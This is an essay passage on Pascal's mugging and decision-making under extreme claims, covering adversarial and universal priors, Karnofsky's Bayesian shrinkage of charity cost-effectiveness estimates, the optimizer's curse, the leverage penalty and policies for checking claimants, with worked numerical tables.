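One reader of *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* replied that the universal prior needs no such correction, because the possible worlds it covers already include plenty of adversaries. The reader thought the main problem was that nobody can compute the prior, and added that even someone who could would have to know that nothing else in her universe had comparable computing power. People with ordinary brains rely on cruder methods, such as punishing anyone who claims to have a deadly device and demands money, whether or not the threat is credible.

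This reply doesn't solve the mugging. The universal prior allows for the possibility that the claimant is lying, and it can be updated on evidence that most strangers who make such offers are liars. But by de Blanc's theorem, expected utilities under this prior still don't converge if utility is unbounded and computable. Another reader suggested making the prior for a bet of expected value X shrink in proportion to 1/X. That discounts large offers but doesn't help detect an adversary, because it discounts an honest claimant's large offer as much as a liar's.

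The universal prior may be unsafe even when no claimant has made the decision-maker an offer. Christiano has argued that it contains adversaries of its own, because some of its hypotheses describe beings who might try to influence the beliefs of anyone using it. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes an earlier view that this wasn't really an attack. If the universal prior takes seriously the possibility that the decision-maker lives in a simulation whose rulers will interfere with her, perhaps she should too. The piece then moves somewhat towards Christiano's view.

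## When the large payoff is real

A decision-maker who turns away every liar may also turn away someone whose offer is real. She can also dismiss a real payoff when nobody is trying to persuade her, because her priors and caps apply to any large estimate, including her own. People who give to charity face this problem when they compare estimates of how much good each donation does, because the highest estimates are often the roughest.

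### Shrinking a rough estimate

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, compares two restaurants. One has three reviews, all five stars, and the other has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second looks like the safer choice despite its lower average. The website BeerAdvocate handles this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. Under that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

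Karnofsky thinks donors should treat charities in a similar way. The decision-maker needs a prior for how much good an action does and a measure of how wrong the estimate is likely to be. If the prior and the estimate's error are both normally distributed, her updated expectation is the average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

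He applies this to Pascal's mugging. Suppose her prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so its error has a standard deviation of X. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X². Her new average is

(X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

The table compares this with two other ways of treating the claim.

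| Claimed value | Error stays at 1 | Error grows with the claim | She gives the claim a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

When the error grows with the claim, claims above 1 count for less the larger they are. The last column shows why Karnofsky distrusts donors who multiply an estimate by some small percentage to be safe. A large enough claim overcomes a fixed discount, even one that looks severe. The decision-maker also has to judge the error for herself, because if a claimant persuades her that his figure is precise, she will use the second column.

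If the claim is true, this defence leads the decision-maker to undervalue it until she has gathered a lot of evidence. Karnofsky recommends looking for several independent lines of evidence. In his model, if she collects independent, equally rough estimates that all put the action's value at X, she needs X² of them before she values it at half of X. That means 100 estimates for a true claim of 10, and a million for a true claim of 1,000.

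Karnofsky doesn't suggest doing this calculation for real charities, because nobody can state the right prior. David Barry, a reader of the post, showed how much the result depends on the prior's width. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed it described the best 5% of them. A typical one would then spend about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of these charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

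### Payoffs that a normal prior rules out

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a forum post written in reply, argues that Karnofsky's result depends on his choice of prior. Under a normal prior, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than the mean. The post quotes Carl Shulman, who points out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A normal prior gives a charity less than one chance in a hundred billion of being seven standard deviations above the median, so a donor who held such a prior would have had to disbelieve the evidence for vaccination.

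A log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution, allows for real large payoffs such as vaccination. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, about one charity in 150 is at least 300 times as good as the typical one. But this prior gives less protection against inflated claims. Suppose that a typical action is worth 1, and that one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7 for both the prior and the error. A claim of X is then worth about 1.28 × √X to the decision-maker, which is 12.8 for a claim of 100 and about 1,280 for a claim of a million. Still larger claims are worth even more, unless the factor by which they may be wrong also grows.

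The reply also warns that if the person who made the estimate already lowered it because such high returns are rare, the decision-maker shouldn't lower it again for that reason.

Shulman also makes a "charity doomsday argument" against both priors. If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting civilisation, then some ways of protecting it, such as tracking asteroids, do immense good per dollar. Both priors assign almost no probability to anything doing that much good. A donor who trusts either prior must therefore conclude that humanity has no great future, much as Yudkowsky's physicist rejected the equations for dark energy.

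The post uses asteroid tracking as a real example. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in any century is about one in a million. Preventing that risk would save about 10,000 of the people now alive, on average. A programme that ruled out an imminent impact of this size cost about $100 million, or about $10,000 per life. The post estimates that international aid saves a life for $1,000, so asteroid tracking is the better investment only for a donor who also gives considerable weight to future generations. The $10,000 figure understates the cost of saving a life this way, since finding an asteroid doesn't deflect it.

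Karnofsky replied that he agreed with the post's title. In his view, the adjustment defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and has no strong argument that it can make a difference. He said his prior describes how much better one action is than another, so it doesn't make any particular event improbable. Suppose a donor thinks one project has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one life. She may have underestimated the second, because the person it saves may help others, with some small chance of an enormous effect.

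The post had already roughly estimated one such effect, in which saving lives in a poor country speeds up economic growth and therefore the settlement of space. By that estimate, $1 million spent on preventing human extinction would match that benefit if it had about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of succeeding. Ordinary aid would need a much stronger long-run effect to close the gap.

The remaining dispute is over how strong a project's evidence has to be. Under the post's example prior, every project saves at least 10 lives per $1 million, one in 1,000 saves at least 1,000, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Projects in the last group are 1,000 times rarer than those in the middle group but save 100 times as many lives, so they need evidence only ten times as strong to be equally attractive. This prior falls faster than 1/N, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number,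 but evidence for a real project can still overcome it.

Karnofsky also appeals to experience, saying that many projects have looked enormously valuable in a quick calculation and few have worked out. The post answers that a few failures prove little against projects that were never given more than, say, a 10% chance of success. Even ten failures in a row would happen 35% of the time if each project had a 10% chance.

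### The best-looking of many honest estimates

High estimates tend to disappoint even if nobody is lying and every estimate is right on average. Suppose two projects are each worth exactly 100, and an analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be 90 or 110. The decision-maker chooses the one with the higher estimate. There is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is 110, so the estimate she acts on averages 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 90 = 105, but the project delivers 100. With ten such projects, the highest estimate is almost always 110.

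*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) presents a short proof. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best project, and its true value is no higher. The chosen project's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best project. That difference averages zero for the best project, because its estimate is right on average, so it averages zero or more for the chosen project.

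The excess grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, it averages 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two options, 1.54 for ten and about 3.2 for a thousand. It shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, which originally printed 0.22.

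*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the decision-maker may still be choosing well. In the example with three options, she picks the best one 73% of the time, though she overestimates its value. But she can choose badly when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose she knows that one charity does 10 units of good per dollar. A hundred speculative charities each do 5, but her estimates for them have errors with a standard deviation of 3. There is a 99% chance that at least one of these estimates exceeds 10, and the highest averages about 12.5. If she trusts the estimates, she will usually choose a charity that does 5 units of good per dollar over the one that does 10.

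A claimant with an extraordinary figure may be sincere but may have made the largest mistake among thousands of people who each estimated something. Gelman compares this to the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated his costs.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, as Karnofsky later proposed for charities. If the prior and the error distribution are right, each adjusted estimate is correct on average given everything the decision-maker has seen, including which option came out highest. Ben-Haim questions where the decision-maker would get those distributions.

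*The best cause will disappoint you*, published by the blogger titotal in February 2026, applies the curse to choosing between charitable causes. It quotes a description of a style of reasoning in which a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another counts no more than an argument that it is 10 times as promising. This limits the damage from a bad estimate, as Huber's caps do. But if the shaky argument is correct, the donor undervalues the cause by a factor of 10,000.

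### The improbability of being human

Recognizing a real large payoff takes less evidence under the leverage penalty than under Karnofsky's normal prior. The leverage penalty's 1/N prior requires about 10 bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, to make a payoff of 1,000 as believable as a payoff of 1. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 requires about 720,000 bits.

Even the stakes of the whole visible universe are within reach of the evidence. Yudkowsky's figure of 10⁻⁶⁸ for humanity's position, in *Pascal’s Muggle*, comes from letting about 10¹¹ humans share responsibility for 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life, with ten occasions on which someone could settle each fate:

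(10¹¹ × 10) / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸.

Ordinary experience easily supplies the 226 bits needed to overcome it.

Suppose a donor goes further and thinks she is one of about 10,000 people who will make a major contribution to preventing human extinction. Only one human in ten million is in that group, so she needs another 23 bits of evidence. Measured in bits, more than nine tenths of the total improbability comes from being a human on Earth. If she accepts that part, she can't dismiss the rest merely because it would make her unusually important.

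She might doubt that she is living in the original universe. If future civilisations run 10²⁰ simulations of experiences like hers for every real case, her expected influence falls by a factor of 10²⁰, but 10⁶⁰ centuries of life are still at stake.

Yudkowsky warns that even a donor whose prior is not extreme can become impossible to convince. She might start by assuming that people who claim to be protecting humanity's future are right only one time in a million, then dismiss every argument they give because deluded people have arguments too. To avoid this, she has to ask how often deluded people produce arguments as good as the ones she has heard.

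### Large stakes without tiny probabilities

Yudkowsky writes in *Pascal's Muggle* that he regrets inventing the term "Pascal's mugging" because people now use it for the feeling of being pressured by any charity that talks about high stakes, whatever the probability. A risk to everyone alive can also be likely, and calling it a mugging doesn't show that it is improbable.

GiveWell reports meeting many people who argue that preventing extinction must be the best cause at "any imaginable probability of success". That argument is a form of Pascal's mugging, because it would work equally well for a project with no realistic chance of achieving anything. The label doesn't apply to someone who estimates the risk of extinction and explains how the project would reduce it.

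*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* gives an example that is harder to classify. Anna Salamon estimated that research on risks from AI would save eight lives per dollar on average, 8,000 times as many as aid that saves a life for $1,000. Even if the money would achieve nothing should the estimate be wrong, a donor would prefer the research if she thought the estimate had more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. That chance is small but still above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The donor's main difficulty is that people are poor judges of whether an argument has a 1 in 800 or a 1 in 80,000 chance of being right, and her decision depends on the difference.

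A small donation can also make an ordinary risk look like a mugging. Suppose a $100 million programme will prevent a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening. A donor asked for $100 can regard her gift as having only a one-in-100-million chance of preventing the disaster. If she refuses for that reason, she makes the same mistake as the operators who never fire at the asteroid.

### Paying a liar and refusing a true offer

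A decision-maker who refuses a true offer loses the payoff minus the price, which may be far more than the price she would lose by paying a liar. This alone doesn't justify paying, because she may meet a great many liars for every honest claimant.

A simple example shows what the best policy depends on. Each claimant asks the decision-maker for $5. She can spend another $1 on a check that catches 95% of liars and never rejects an honest claimant. The table shows her average gain per claimant, which is zero if she refuses everyone.

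| Share of claimants who are honest | What an honest one delivers | Pay everyone | Check first | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | $1,000 | $895.00 | $894.48 | Pay |
| 1 in 400 | $1,000 | −$2.50 | $1.24 | Check |
| 1 in a million | $1,000 | −$5.00 | −$1.25 | Refuse |
| 1 in a million | $10 million | $5.00 | $8.75 | Check |

The cost of checking matters most in the middle of the range. If the check cost $3, she should refuse everyone in the second row, including the honest claimant with $1,000 to give. A cheaper check would let her accept true offers she now has to refuse. A policy of paying also attracts more liars, so their share isn't fixed.

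Karnofsky similarly argues that donors who take charities' estimates literally see no reason to pay for an investigation, and that a charity then does better by announcing a promising programme than by publishing details that might show disappointing results. A donor who factors in her own doubts has a reason to investigate. In the last row of the table, checking first is worth $3.75 more per claimant than paying everyone.

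The last two rows differ only in the size of the real payoffs, and she can hardly learn from experience which row she is in. In either row, paying 10,000 claimants would cost her $50,000, and there is a 99% chance that all of them would be lying. So her choice between refusing and checking depends on her beliefs about payoffs so rare that she will probably never see one.

Her records will also tend to make her too cautious. They show every $5 she lost to a liar, but not what the claimants she refused would have delivered. She can correct for this only by following up on offers she turned down, or by learning from people who accepted similar ones. Donors, for example, know how much good vaccination does because other people paid for it and measured the results.
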